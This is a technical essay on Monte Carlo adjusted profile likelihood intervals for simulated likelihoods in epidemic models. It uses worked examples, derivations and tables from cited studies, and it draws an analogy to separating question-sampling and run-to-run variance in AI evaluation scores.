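# Simulation error in confidence intervals: Monte Carlo profile likelihood and the auditing of AI evaluation scores

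## Likelihoods estimated by simulation and scores estimated from sampled answers

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for the part chance played in producing it. In the textbook case, chance enters only through the sample. A pollster who had telephoned a different thousand voters would have got a slightly different figure. Many estimates also depend on random numbers drawn by a computer. An epidemiologist who fits a detailed model of a measles outbreak usually cannot calculate how probable the recorded cases are under the model, and so estimates that probability by simulating the outbreak many times. An AI language model's test score also depends on random draws, because the model samples its answers and may pass a question on one run and fail it on the next. Repeating either computation on the same data changes the result. The problem is to decide how wide an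 interval should be when the estimate depends on random draws as well as on a sample.

*Monte Carlo profile confidence intervals for dynamic systems* (Ionides, Breto and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Monte Carlo adjusted profile (MCAP), which widens a likelihood-based interval to allow for simulation error. ("Monte Carlo" means computation with random draws.) Its examples come from infectious disease. AI evaluations raise a similar question about scores estimated from sampled answers, rather than likelihoods estimated by simulation.

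### Likelihood, curvature and standard error

Suppose that 14 of 20 patients respond to a drug, and that each patient has the same unknown chance θ of responding, independently of the others. A statistical model of this kind gives a probability for every possible set of data at every value of its parameters. The likelihood is that probability at the data that actually occurred, taken as a function of the parameters (for continuous measurements, a probability density takes its place). Here it is proportional to θ¹⁴(1 − θ)⁶. Statisticians mostly work with its logarithm, the log likelihood:

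ℓ(θ) = 14 log θ + 6 log(1 − θ) + constant

The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of θ that maximizes ℓ, here 14/20 = 0.7. The likelihood ranks values of θ by how probable they make the observed data. It is not a probability distribution for θ, so it does not show how probable the values themselves are.

A different sample of twenty patients would have given a different estimate. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples of twenty patients. For a proportion θ, it is √(θ(1 − θ)/20), or about 0.10 at θ = 0.7.

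The shape of the log likelihood leads to the same figure. If ℓ has a sharp peak, values slightly away from the maximum fit the data much worse, and the data pin θ down closely; if the peak is broad, they do not. Fisher information is the measure of this curvature: the second derivative of the log likelihood at its maximum, with the sign reversed. For the drug it is 20/(0.7 × 0.3), about 95, and the standard error is one over its square root, 1/√95 ≈ 0.10. (Strictly, this is the *observed* Fisher information. The expected version averages the curvature over all the data sets that the model could generate. In this example the two agree.)

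A normally distributed quantity falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is therefore the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here from 0.50 to 0.90.

### The profile interval and its cutoff

Another way to build an interval is to keep every value of θ whose log likelihood is within a cutoff δ of the maximum. With δ = 1.92, the drug's interval runs from 0.48 to 0.87. It extends further below 0.7 than above it because this log likelihood falls faster towards 1.

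The number 1.92 comes from the 1.96 of the ordinary interval. Suppose the log likelihood of a parameter φ is exactly quadratic around its maximum φ̂, with Fisher information I:

ℓ(φ) = ℓ(φ̂) − I(φ − φ̂)²/2

The standard error is 1/√I, so the ends of the ordinary 95% interval lie at a distance of 1.96/√I from φ̂. Put that distance into the formula and I cancels:

drop = I × (1.96/√I)²/2 = 1.96²/2 = 1.92

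Ionides (2018) points out in *Monte Carlo adjusted profile likelihood, with applications to spatiotemporal and phylodynamic inference* that the two intervals are therefore identical when the log likelihood is quadratic. The likelihood ratio test leads to the same cutoff. *A double‐Cox model for non‐proportional hazards survival analysis with frailty*, a paper on survival times, includes a value of a single parameter in the 95% interval if twice the drop in log likelihood is at most 3.84, so the drop itself can be at most 1.92. The 3.84 is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

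When the log likelihood is not quadratic, the two intervals differ, as they do for the drug. The likelihood interval has the advantage that, unlike the plus-or-minus interval, it does not depend on the scale. An analyst who prefers odds to probabilities can convert its two ends (0.48 and 0.87 become odds of about 0.94 and 6.6) and get the same interval that a fresh calculation in odds would give.

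Most models have more than one unknown parameter. Let φ be the parameter of interest and ψ all the others. The profile log likelihood is the best log likelihood that each value of φ can reach when ψ is free to vary:

ℓᴾ(φ) = max over ψ of ℓ(φ, ψ)

The profile interval is the set of φ for which ℓᴾ(φ) lies within δ of its maximum. For example, suppose ten measurements from a normal distribution have an average of 5 and an average squared deviation of 4, and the parameter of interest is the unknown mean. At a mean of 5, the best-fitting variance is 4. At a mean of 6, it is 4 + 1² = 5 and the profile drops by (10/2) × log(5/4) = 1.12, so 6 is in the interval. At a mean of 7, the best-fitting variance is 8 and the drop is 3.47, so 7 is outside it. Holding the variance at 4 would give a drop of 1.25 instead of 1.12 at a mean of 6, and so a narrower interval, because it leaves out the uncertainty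 about the variance.

In their teaching slides *Lesson 3*, King and Ionides (2025) call a confidence interval a claim about reproducibility. If the model is correct, 95% of the data sets it could produce will lead to a 95% interval that contains the true value. Coverage is the proportion that a method actually achieves. In the drug example, if the true θ is 0.7, the interval with cutoff 1.92 contains 0.7 whenever between 10 and 17 of the 20 patients respond. This happens with probability 94.7%, which is the interval's coverage at that θ. In problems where coverage is harder to calculate, analysts estimate it by simulating many data sets from known parameter values and counting how often the interval contains the true value.

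### Likelihoods that need simulation

All of this requires calculating ℓ, which is often impossible in models with latent variables. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that affects the data, so the likelihood has to average over all its possible values.

Suppose a clinic receives three reports of an infection. The number of infected people is latent and equally likely to be 4 or 12, and each infected person reports with probability θ. At θ = 1/2, the probability of exactly three reports is 0.25 if 4 people are infected and 0.054 if 12 are, so the likelihood is the average of the two, 0.152. This average is easy to compute because the latent variable has only two possible values. In an epidemic model, the latent variable is the whole course of the outbreak, and the average becomes a high-dimensional integral that, as King and Ionides note, has no analytical solution except in the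 simplest cases.

The Monte Carlo alternative is to draw the latent variable J times from the model, calculate the probability of the data for each draw, and take the mean. Ten draws for the clinic might contain seven 4s and three 12s, which gives an estimate of 0.191. Another ten might contain four 4s and six 12s, which gives 0.132. On the log scale these estimates are −1.66 and −2.02, against an exact value of −1.88. The clinic's reports were the same each time. The exact likelihood is a fixed function of θ, but the analyst has only noisy estimates of it.

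Ionides and colleagues accordingly separate two kinds of error in a parameter estimate. Statistical error arises because the data are a random sample, and it would remain even if the likelihood were calculated perfectly. Monte Carlo error arises because the calculation uses a finite number of random draws. More computing reduces only the Monte Carlo error.

### The law of total variance

A standard identity combines the two errors. In words: the total variance of a quantity is the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group averages. In symbols, for a random quantity Y and a second random quantity X that determines the group,

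Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])

where E stands for the expected value and the vertical bar means "given".

Half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it once, and records 1 for heads and 0 for tails. For either kind of coin, the variance of the result is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The expected result is 0.9 or 0.1 depending on the coin, and the variance of those two values is 0.16. The total variance is 0.25, the same as for a single toss of a fair coin. One toss per coin therefore can't distinguish this bag from a bag of fair coins, but a second toss of each coin begins to.

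For an estimate from a simulated likelihood, let Y be the estimate and X the data. The first term is then the Monte Carlo variance, which remains when the data stay the same and the computer draws new random numbers. The second term is the statistical variance, provided that the simulation errors average to zero. Ionides and colleagues use this split to obtain a combined standard error.

### How an evaluation produces a score

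An AI evaluation uses a suite of N questions or tasks. For each question, the model under test generates an output by sampling it piece by piece from probabilities it computes. A grader then converts the output into a number, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The grader can be an answer key, a program that runs tests, or a second model acting as judge. The evaluator may run each question R times, and the score is the average of the N × R grades.

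Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, followed this pattern with 16 models and 99 programming problems from LeetCode. They collected five runs per problem under each of two prompts, submitted every solution to LeetCode's judge, and gave a run a score of 1 only if the judge accepted its solution. In their notation, question i has a success probability pᵢ, the chance that the model passes it on any one run. An evaluator can't observe pᵢ directly and sees only the passes and fails from some runs.

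Repeating the runs shows part of the uncertainty in a score. The technical report *Jais 3* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centric models, describes running each model three times on every benchmark, with identical prompts and settings but a new random seed each time, and gives the mean and standard deviation of the three scores. Its judge models always choose their most probable next word, so the grading adds no sampling variation. The standard deviation therefore reflects variation in the sampled answers but not in the choice of questions, since all three runs used the same ones.

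### Two targets for one score

Whether the choice of questions matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the expected score on exactly the questions in the suite, while generalized accuracy is the expected score over the wider population of questions the suite is taken to represent.

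A suite of two questions is enough to distinguish them. Each coin in the earlier bag of coins can represent a question. In the wider population, the model passes half the questions with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, so generalized accuracy is 0.5. The evaluator draws two questions, both happen to be easy, and the model attempts each twice.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Success probability |
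|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | pass | pass | 0.9 |
| Question B | pass | fail | 0.9 |

The score is 3/4 = 0.75. It underestimates benchmark accuracy, which is 0.9 for this suite, by 0.15 and overestimates generalized accuracy, which is 0.5, by 0.25. A thousand more runs on questions A and B would bring the score close to 0.9, which would nearly eliminate the first error but increase the second to about 0.4.

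The standard errors differ as well. With the suite fixed, the score is an average of four independent grades that each have variance 0.09, so its variance is 0.09/4 = 0.0225 and its standard error 0.15. For generalized accuracy the law of total variance adds a term for the draw of the questions. The suite's benchmark accuracy could have been 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and the variance of that is 0.08. The total is 0.1025 and the standard error 0.32, more than twice as large, from the same four grades. (A general formula for any number of questions and runs follows the same split.)

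Neither target is correct in all cases. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, says that the specific questions matter in a driving knowledge test whose questions are published, but argues that most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability, so the noise from sampling questions must be included. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also takes the second view and treats the questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population". Inference beyond the specific questions depends heavily on that assumption. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems on LeetCode, which are not a random sample, and they call the wider-population reading of their own data an idealisation.

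Published error bars do not all describe uncertainty about the same quantity. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how models count objects in images, treats two single runs as different only if their scores are at least 1.96 × √2 × σ apart, where σ is the standard deviation across repeats on a frozen set of questions. This rule suits accuracy on those questions, but it does not give a margin for new questions because it omits the variance from sampling questions.

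### From simulated likelihoods to sampled answers

The two problems have a similar structure. The suite corresponds to the data, the runs correspond to the simulation draws, and the law of total variance splits the error in both. Applying the profile method to AI evaluations because of this similarity is this report's own analysis, not an established practice. The component results come from the works named beside them.

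The analogy has an obvious weakness because the randomness in a simulated likelihood comes from the analyst's computation, and an exact calculation, if one were possible, would eliminate it. The model under test produces the randomness in an evaluation, so its users will see the same variability each time they ask it something. Averaging over many runs gives a better estimate of the expected score, but it does not make any single answer more reliable.

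## How simulation error distorts an estimated likelihood

In symbols, a likelihood that averages over a latent variable x is

L(θ) = ∫ g(y | x; θ) dP_θ(x)

where y is the data, P_θ the distribution that the model gives to x, and g the probability of the data once x is known. Its estimate from J draws X₁, …, X_J is

L̂(θ) = (1/J) Σ g(y | Xⱼ; θ)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated simulations is exactly L(θ) for any J, even J = 1. But intervals use its logarithm, which is biased. Park (2023), in *Scalable simulation-based inference for implicitly defined models using a metamodel*, derives the direction of this bias from Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm curves downward, the average of the logs is at most the log of the average, so the expected log of the estimate is at or below the true log likelihood.

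In the clinic example, ten draws are as likely to contain seven 4s as three. Seven give a likelihood estimate of 0.191 and three give 0.113, and both are 0.039 away from the true 0.152. On the log scale, however, the high estimate is 0.23 too high and the low one 0.30 too low. Averaged over every possible set of ten draws, the log likelihood comes out 0.022 too low. (Any curved function of a noisy average has a bias of this kind, including pass@k, an AI evaluation score that counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.)

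The size of the bias depends on how much g varies from draw to draw. Let c² be the relative variance of g, meaning its variance divided by the square of its mean. Then L̂ = L(1 + u), where u has mean zero and variance c²/J. For small u, log(1 + u) ≈ u − u²/2, and taking the mean and variance gives

bias of log L̂ ≈ −c²/(2J)

variance of log L̂ ≈ c²/J

For the clinic, c² is 0.42, so with ten draws the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.20 and a bias of −0.021, close to the exact bias of −0.022.

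### How the error grows with the data

With N independent observations, each with its own J draws, the log likelihood is a sum of N terms and the errors add up:

total bias ≈ −Nc²/(2J)

total variance ≈ Nc²/J

where c² is now the average over observations. Take N = 500, J = 100 and c² = 1. The bias is −2.5 log units and the variance is 5, which makes the standard deviation 2.24. The cutoff for a 95% interval is only 1.92. Two evaluations at the same θ, with nothing changed except the random numbers, will differ by more than 1.92 over half the time. An interval read directly off such points would depend mostly on luck.

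Ionides and colleagues consider simulation error fairly harmless when it is small compared with one log unit. In this case, reducing its standard deviation to 1 takes 500 draws per observation, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 50,000, or 25 million simulations for each point on the profile. The bias falls faster, because halving it takes only twice as many draws, while halving the standard deviation takes four times as many.

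All this assumes that the analyst can estimate the likelihood of each observation separately. Simulating the latent variables for the whole data set at once and averaging the joint probabilities gives a much noisier estimate. The relative variance of one such draw is (1 + c²)ᴺ − 1, which is about a million for c² = 1 and only 20 observations. In an epidemic, the latent state carries over from week to week, so the analyst can't treat the weeks as independent. The usual tool is a particle filter, which runs many simulated copies of the epidemic. After each new observation, it duplicates the copies that fit the observation well and discards those that fit badly. The variance of its likelihood estimate still grows exponentially with the length of the series, as Park notes, but the variance of the log often grows only linearly.

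The link between bias and variance also holds for particle filters. Bérard, Del Moral and Doucet (2013), in *A Lognormal Central Limit Theorem for Particle Approximations of Normalizing Constants*, proved that if the number of copies grows in proportion to the length of the series, the error in the log likelihood approaches a normal distribution whose mean is minus half its variance. The mean of −2.5 and variance of 5 above have the same ratio. It arises because the likelihood estimate itself is unbiased, so the exponential of the log error must average 1. If the log error is normal with mean m and variance v, that average is exp(m + v/2), which equals 1 only when m = −v/2.

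An analyst could therefore repeat the evaluation several times, estimate the variance, and add half of it back. This is reasonable when the errors are close to normal. In general, the bias also depends on the tails of the error distribution, and Park warns that estimating the bias then involves a lot of simulation noise.

### What the bias does to a profile

Ionides and colleagues write each evaluated point on a profile as the exact profile log likelihood plus a bias plus noise with mean zero. What the bias does to the interval depends on its shape. Suppose the exact profile is quadratic with maximum φ̂ and Fisher information I, and that near φ̂ the bias is

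b₀ + b₁(φ − φ̂) − b₂(φ − φ̂)²/2

The sum is another quadratic. Its maximum lies at φ̂ + b₁/(I + b₂) and its curvature is I + b₂.

A constant bias, b₀, does not change the interval, because the interval depends only on how far the profile drops below its own maximum. A bias of −2.5 log units at every parameter value, for example, lowers the profile and its maximum equally.

A linear bias moves the interval without changing its width. With I = 100, the standard error is 0.1, and a slope of b₁ = 5 moves the maximum by 0.05, or half a standard error. This shift lowers the interval's coverage from 95% to 92%. A slope of 10 lowers it to 83%.

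A curved bias changes the width of the confidence interval. With b₂ = 44, the estimated profile is more sharply curved than the true one, so the interval extends 0.163 to each side instead of 0.196, and coverage falls to about 90%. A negative b₂ would make the interval too wide.

How strongly the bias slopes and bends depends on how c² changes with φ. In the toy model that Ionides and colleagues use for testing, the log of each observation is a latent normal variable with mean φ and variance σ², plus normal noise with the same variance. Here c² has an exact formula. For an observation whose log lies at a distance z from φ,

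1 + c² = (2/√3) exp(z²/(6σ²))

c² is 0.15 for an observation in the middle of the distribution and 3.4 for one that is two standard deviations out, and it averages 1 over data generated at the true φ. As φ moves away from its true value, the observations fit worse, so c² rises and the bias becomes more negative. With σ known and J large, this change in bias multiplies the curvature of the log likelihood by about 1 + 2/J on average. The interval becomes 1% too narrow at J = 100 and about 9% too narrow at J = 10. In this model, with N = 500 and J = 100, the noise of 2.24 log units is a serious problem, but the bias of −2.5 has little effect on the interval because it is on average nearly constant across it.

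Ionides and colleagues assume that the bias is roughly constant because informative data leave only a narrow range of φ to consider. They concede that this assumption is hard to check in a demanding problem, since there is no nearly unbiased estimate to compare with.

### How many draws are enough

Economists have studied the same difficulty for decades in simulated maximum likelihood, where they choose the θ that maximizes the simulated log likelihood. Their latent variables are typically the unobserved tastes behind people's choices, and they simulate J draws for each person.

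Their main result follows from the formula for the shifted maximum. As N grows, the slope of the bias and the Fisher information both grow in proportion to N, so the shift b₁/I stays of order 1/J, while the standard error shrinks like 1/√N. Measured in standard errors, the shift is therefore of order √N/J, and it vanishes only if J grows faster than √N.

Lee (1995), in *Asymptotic Bias in Simulated Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Choice Models*, worked out this bias for discrete choice models. If J grows only in proportion to √N, the bias remains a fixed fraction of the standard error however large the sample. According to Zhu (2026), in *Estimation of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, the estimate converges to the true value as long as J grows with N, however slowly. If J grows faster than √N, the estimate also has the same limiting distribution as exact maximum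 likelihood, so the usual standard errors apply.

Simulated maximum likelihood is inconsistent when the number of draws is fixed, meaning that the estimate converges to a wrong value as the data grow. Kaido, Li and Rysman (2018), in *Moment Inequalities in the Context of Simulated and Predicted Variables*, credit Gouriéroux and Monfort with showing this in 1996. In the toy model, with one draw per observation and σ² unknown, the estimate of σ² converges to twice the true value.

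These rates do not tell an analyst which J to use. *Interdependent Hitting Times* (Abbring and Yu, 2026) reports a simulation study of a model of when the members of a group quit. An example is the large stores in a declining shopping mall, where one closure makes the others less profitable. The latent variables determine how much each store will tolerate before it closes. For each of four designs, Abbring and Yu generated 100 data sets from known parameter values and estimated seven parameters by simulated maximum likelihood. They then compared the actual spread of the estimates with the average reported standard error. The standard errors came from a formula that is valid when J grows faster than √N, so they made no allowance for simulation error. The table gives the results for the correlation between the stores' latent variables, whose true value was 0.2.

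| Design | Stores per mall | Malls (N) | Draws (J) | Actual spread | Reported standard error | Time per data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.168 | 0.095 | 36 minutes |
| B | 2 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.140 | 0.135 | 6.6 hours |
| C | 2 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.095 | 0.074 | about 25 hours |
| D | 5 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.047 | 0.038 | over 18 hours |

In design A, the reported standard error is little more than half the actual spread. If the estimates were normal and centered on the true value, a nominal 95% interval of that width would cover the true value about 73% of the time. Four of the seven standard errors in this design were severely too small. The other three were roughly right, so an analyst who checked only those would have missed the problem. The number of draws might also have seemed sufficient, since 1,000 is about 45 times √500.

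Using ten times as many draws closed most of the gap between the reported standard error and the actual spread. More than half of the improvement came from the reported standard error, which rose from 0.095 to 0.135, and the rest from a fall in the actual spread. The reported standard error was probably too small because simulation noise enlarges the gradients of the log likelihood, and the formula treats larger gradients as more information in the data.

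Part of the gap reopened in design C, where N was four times as large and J the same. Abbring and Yu take the √N condition as a guide and conclude that J should at least double there, which would push the computing time past 50 hours. (With only 100 data sets per design, the measured spreads are themselves uncertain by about 7%, so small differences in the table mean little.)

Corrections for the bias have had mixed results. Lee introduced an adjustment that reduced it in some of his experiments. Abbring and Yu tried a jackknife, which estimates bias by recomputing the estimate from subsets of the data, but it did not let them use fewer draws.

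The method of simulated moments, which avoids the logarithm, worked better. It picks the parameters whose simulated averages, such as the mean time to the first closure, match the averages in the data. Simulation errors in an average cancel out over many observations, so this method converges to the truth even with one draw per observation. With 500 two-store malls and 100 draws, it took under seven minutes per data set, and its average standard error for the correlation, 0.183, was slightly larger than the actual spread of the estimates, 0.166. It loses some precision because the chosen averages do not use all the information in the data. The best run of simulated maximum likelihood on malls of the same kind had a spread of 0.140.

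### Fixing the random seed

A computer generates its random numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If the analyst reuses one seed at every θ, the simulated log likelihood becomes a deterministic function of θ. Neighboring points share nearly the same error, so the scatter between them disappears and a standard optimizer can find the maximum, but the curve still contains the shared error.

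The toy model shows this with one draw per observation. Let yᵢ be the i-th observation and εᵢ its standard normal draw, held fixed while φ varies. With σ known, the simulated log likelihood is

−Σ (log yᵢ − φ − σεᵢ)²/(2σ²) + constant

This is a perfect parabola in φ, with no visible noise. The exact maximum likelihood estimate of φ is the average of the log yᵢ, but this parabola peaks at that average minus σ times the average of the εᵢ, so a different seed would move the peak. With σ = 1 and N = 50, the exact estimate has a standard error of 0.20. The estimate from the parabola has a true standard error of 0.245, because it contains both statistical and Monte Carlo error. But the parabola's curvature implies a standard error of 0.14, and an interval with the usual cutoff of 1.92 covers the true φ only 74% of the time.

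Repeating the analysis with several seeds shows how much simulation error moves the peak. It does not correct the curvature, which is too high with every seed. More draws reduce both problems.

Seed fixing also works only if the simulated likelihood changes smoothly with θ while the random numbers stay fixed. A crude simulator that counts how often the simulated outcome equals the observed one does not give a smooth likelihood, because the count jumps between whole numbers. *Importance sampling* does, because the draws stay fixed and θ changes only their weights. *Scenario Sampling for Large Supermodular Games* (2023) describes this smoothness as a practical advantage because it allows gradient-based maximization with many parameters.

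In an epidemic simulation, a slightly higher infection rate can make one infection happen earlier, and every later random number then applies to a different event. In a particle filter, a tiny change in θ can change which copies the filter keeps. Ionides and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the seed for relatively small calculations, but say this can become difficult or impossible for complex, coupled, nonlinear systems. In their toy study, they fixed the seed while maximizing over σ at each profile point but changed it between points, so the noise stayed visible. The MCAP method relies on that scatter to measure the Monte Carlo error and raise the cutoff.

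### Simulating the gradient without bias

The bias comes from taking the logarithm of a noisy average, and some models let the analyst avoid that step. Maximum likelihood needs only the score, the gradient of the log likelihood, which is zero at the maximum. *SAUSS* (Lee, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the score of the observed data equals the expected value, given the data, of the score the analyst would compute if the latent variable were known. Averaging this second score over any fixed number of draws of the latent variable from its distribution given the data therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the first.

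For the clinic at θ = 1/2, the score would be 4 if 4 people were infected and −12 if 12 were. Given three reports, these cases have probabilities 0.823 and 0.177, so the expected score is 0.823 × 4 − 0.177 × 12 = 1.17, which is the exact slope of the log likelihood. A single conditional draw gives either 4 or −12. Both are far from 1.17, but the estimate is unbiased, and averaging more draws reduces its variance.

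Lee and colleagues use such scores in stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small random batch of observations and moves θ a short way in the direction given by the simulated score, then averages the values of θ along the path. Their confidence intervals account for the variance that the simulation adds. In their tests on models of choice among several alternatives, the method produced an estimate in every reported run, including cases where the standard simulated maximum likelihood program produced none.

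The requirement for exact draws of the latent variable given the data is hard to meet. When the data are a person's choice among a few alternatives, the analyst can simulate the person's tastes and keep only the draws that lead to the observed choice. This method is impractical for a whole epidemic, because almost no simulated course would reproduce every weekly case count.

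## The Monte Carlo adjusted profile interval, step by step

For a realistic epidemic model, the analyst usually has only noisy estimates of the log likelihood. Ionides and colleagues designed MCAP for cases where no practical amount of computing would remove the noise. The analyst fits a smooth curve through many noisy points, uses their scatter to estimate how far the noise could have moved the curve's peak, and raises the cutoff accordingly.

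### Computing the noisy profile

The analyst picks K values of the parameter of interest, φ₁ to φ_K, and at each one maximizes the likelihood over all the other parameters. Ionides and colleagues do this by iterated filtering, a form of particle filter in which every simulated copy of the epidemic carries its own slightly different parameter values. Yang, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic models for panel data*, compare it to natural selection because the filter randomly alters the parameter values and the copies that fit the data best pass their values on. The alterations shrink with each pass through the data, so the values settle near a maximum.

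The parameters keep changing during the search, so the likelihood it produces is only approximate. *A tutorial on panel data analysis using partially observed Markov processes* (Bretó, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024) therefore re-evaluates each point several times with an ordinary particle filter. It demonstrates the evaluation on 50 simulated populations, a case simple enough to have an exact log likelihood, 2068.2. Averaging the likelihoods from ten filter runs separately for each population, then multiplying the averages, gave a log likelihood of 2067.9 with a standard error of 1.1. Averaging the likelihood of the whole panel instead gave 2066.5.

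Each point on the profile then has the form

estimate at φₖ = ℓᴾ(φₖ) + β + εₖ

where β is a bias that is the same at every point and εₖ is independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. Searches that stop short of the maximum also lower the points, which adds to both β and the noise.

### The smoothed profile and the parabola

MCAP smooths the points by local quadratic regression. For each value of φ, the smoother fits a parabola to the nearby points by weighted least squares and takes the parabola's height at φ. The span, λ, is the fraction of the points used in each fit. A point at distance d from φ gets the weight (1 − (d/h)³)³, where h is the distance at which the weight reaches zero. The estimate φ̂ is the value of φ at which the smoothed profile is highest.

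The algorithm then fits a single parabola, −aφ² + bφ + c, using the weights that apply at φ̂. A parabola is justified by *local asymptotic normality*, the property that with enough data a log likelihood is close to quadratic around its maximum. The algorithm uses the parabola only to calculate the cutoff. It takes the ends of the interval from the smoothed profile, so the interval can extend further on one side of φ̂ than the other.

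### Two standard errors and a new cutoff

The parabola peaks at b/(2a), and its second derivative is −2a. The estimated Fisher information is therefore 2a, and the statistical error is

SE_stat = 1/√(2a)

The Monte Carlo error comes from the scatter of the points around the parabola. Standard regression formulas turn that scatter into variances for a and b and a covariance between them. Small errors Δa and Δb in the coefficients move the peak by about Δb/(2a) − bΔa/(2a²). Taking the variance of this expression (the delta method) gives

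SE_mc² = (1/(4a²)) × [Var(b) − (2b/a) Cov(a, b) + (b²/a²) Var(a)]

The formula is simpler if the analyst measures φ from the peak. Then b = 0, and SE_mc is the standard error of b divided by 2a, which is the uncertainty about the slope at the peak divided by the curvature.

By the law of total variance, the two variances add:

SE_total² = SE_mc² + SE_stat²

The preprint by Ionides and colleagues has an extra square root over the right-hand side of this formula, which would equate a variance with a standard error. Their R code and the later Python version in pypomp both add the two variances correctly. The pypomp documentation page *Monte Carlo Adjusted Profile* defines the total standard error as the square root of the sum of squares.

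The last step converts the total standard error into a cutoff. The ends of the interval should lie z standard errors from the peak, with z = 1.96 for 95%, and at a distance d from its peak the parabola has dropped by ad². The cutoff is therefore

δ = a × (z × SE_total)² = z² × (a × SE_mc² + 1/2)

Since a = 1/(2 SE_stat²), for a 95% interval this is the same as

δ = 1.92 × (1 + SE_mc²/SE_stat²)

Without Monte Carlo error, the cutoff is the usual 1.92. If the Monte Carlo error equals the statistical error, the cutoff doubles to 3.84 and the interval becomes √2 times as wide, because the width of an interval on a parabola is proportional to the square root of the cutoff.

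### A worked example

Suppose that the exact profile is −12.5φ². This is the typical curvature in the toy model of Ionides and colleagues with 50 observations and σ = 1. The statistical error is 1/√25 = 0.2. The analyst evaluates the profile at 21 evenly spaced points from −0.5 to 0.5 and gives them all equal weight in the fit. The squares of the 21 values of φ add up to 1.925, so Var(b) = s²/1.925 and

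SE_mc = s/(2 × 12.5 × √1.925) = 0.029s

| Noise per point (s) | SE_mc | Cutoff δ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.92 | ±0.392 |
| 1 | 0.029 | 1.96 | ±0.396 |
| 5 | 0.144 | 2.92 | ±0.483 |

Noise of 5 log units per point makes the interval only 23% wider, even though the exact profile drops just 3.1 log units from its peak to the ends of the range.

These figures assume that the analyst knows the curvature. In practice, the analyst estimates a from the same noisy points, and the standard error of that estimate in this design is 2.7s. With s = 1, SE_stat is therefore uncertain by about 11%. With s = 5, the standard error of a is 13.4, which is more than a itself, and about one fitted parabola in six would curve upward and have no maximum. The cutoff of 2.92 is correct for the true curvature, but an analyst could not rely on getting it from these 21 points.

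The weights also affect the cutoff. With the default span of 0.75, only about 13 of the 21 points have any weight in the parabola fit, and the outermost of those have very little. For the same true curvature, the cutoff rises to about 2.3 for s = 1 and above 10 for s = 5. Ionides and colleagues report that the default has suited most of their problems, but they choose the span partly by looking at the fit.

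### Why pooling the points works

Every point on the profile contributes to the estimated position of the peak, so the independent errors partly cancel. Bretó and colleagues explain that evaluations at neighboring values of φ act as extra Monte Carlo replication. The exact profile is usually smooth, so an analyst can treat departures from a smooth curve as simulation error. The constant bias β does not affect the interval.

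In the worked example, using four times as many points over the same range would halve SE_mc. Using four times as many draws at each point would also halve it, if the variance of the noise falls in proportion to the number of draws. The two options take about the same amount of computation, but only adding draws also reduces the bias.

Spreading the same 21 points between −1 and 1 would also halve SE_mc, without any extra computation, and would cut the standard error of a to a quarter. With s = 5, the cutoff would be 2.17, and the fitted parabola would be very unlikely to curve upward. However, the true profile may not be close to quadratic over the wider range.

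Ning, Ionides and Ritov (2020), in *Scalable Monte Carlo Inference and Rescaled Local Asymptotic Normality*, studied how wide the range should be as the data grow. Their example is the log likelihood −nθ², where n is the number of observations, evaluated at 21 points with √n draws per observation. With a million observations, the noise has a standard deviation of about 32 log units. If the points extend 1/√n to each side, which is the scale of the statistical error, the log likelihood drops by only 1 unit and the noise hides the curve. If they extend n^(−1/4) to each side, the log likelihood drops by 1,000 units and the curve is clearly visible.

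Ning and colleagues proved that on the wider scale SE_mc²/SE_stat² tends to zero if the number of draws per observation grows faster than √n, the same rate that simulated maximum likelihood needs. They fit a cubic instead of a parabola because the asymmetry of the log likelihood starts to matter over the wider range. Bretó and colleagues cite this theory in support of MCAP, but the proof covers only a single parameter and independent observations. Ning and colleagues left the extension to profile likelihoods for later work.

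If the range of φ and the number of draws per observation stay fixed as N grows, the curvature and the variance of the noise both grow in proportion to N. SE_mc² is proportional to the variance of the noise divided by the square of the curvature, so it shrinks like 1/N, as SE_stat² does, and the cutoff stays the same. This is why Ionides and colleagues expect the method to keep working for larger panels of data, even when the error of each point grows far beyond one log unit. Bayesian methods that put a simulated likelihood inside a Markov chain work most efficiently when that error is about one log unit, a level Ionides and colleagues considered unattainable in their applications.

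### Three infectious-disease applications

Ionides and colleagues applied MCAP to three profiles. The table's last column is √(δ/1.92). For a quadratic profile, this is the ratio of the interval's width to its width without Monte Carlo error.

| Data | SE_stat | SE_mc | δ | Computing | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV genetic sequences | 0.32 | 0.151 | 2.35 | 10 days on 500 cores | 1.1 |
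| Polio cases by US state | 0.013 | 0.033 | 13.6 | 24 hours on 300 cores | 2.7 |
| Simulated measles in 20 cities | 0.18 | 1.00 | 61.6 | not given | 5.7 |

The HIV profile is for a parameter that measures transmission from recently infected, diagnosed people in southeast Michigan. The data are genetic sequences of the virus, and the model describes their evolution together with the spread of the infection. Individual points on the profile are very noisy, but pooling them reduces the Monte Carlo error to less than half the statistical error. The profile already took 120,000 core-hours to compute, and removing the remaining Monte Carlo error would have narrowed the interval by only about a tenth.

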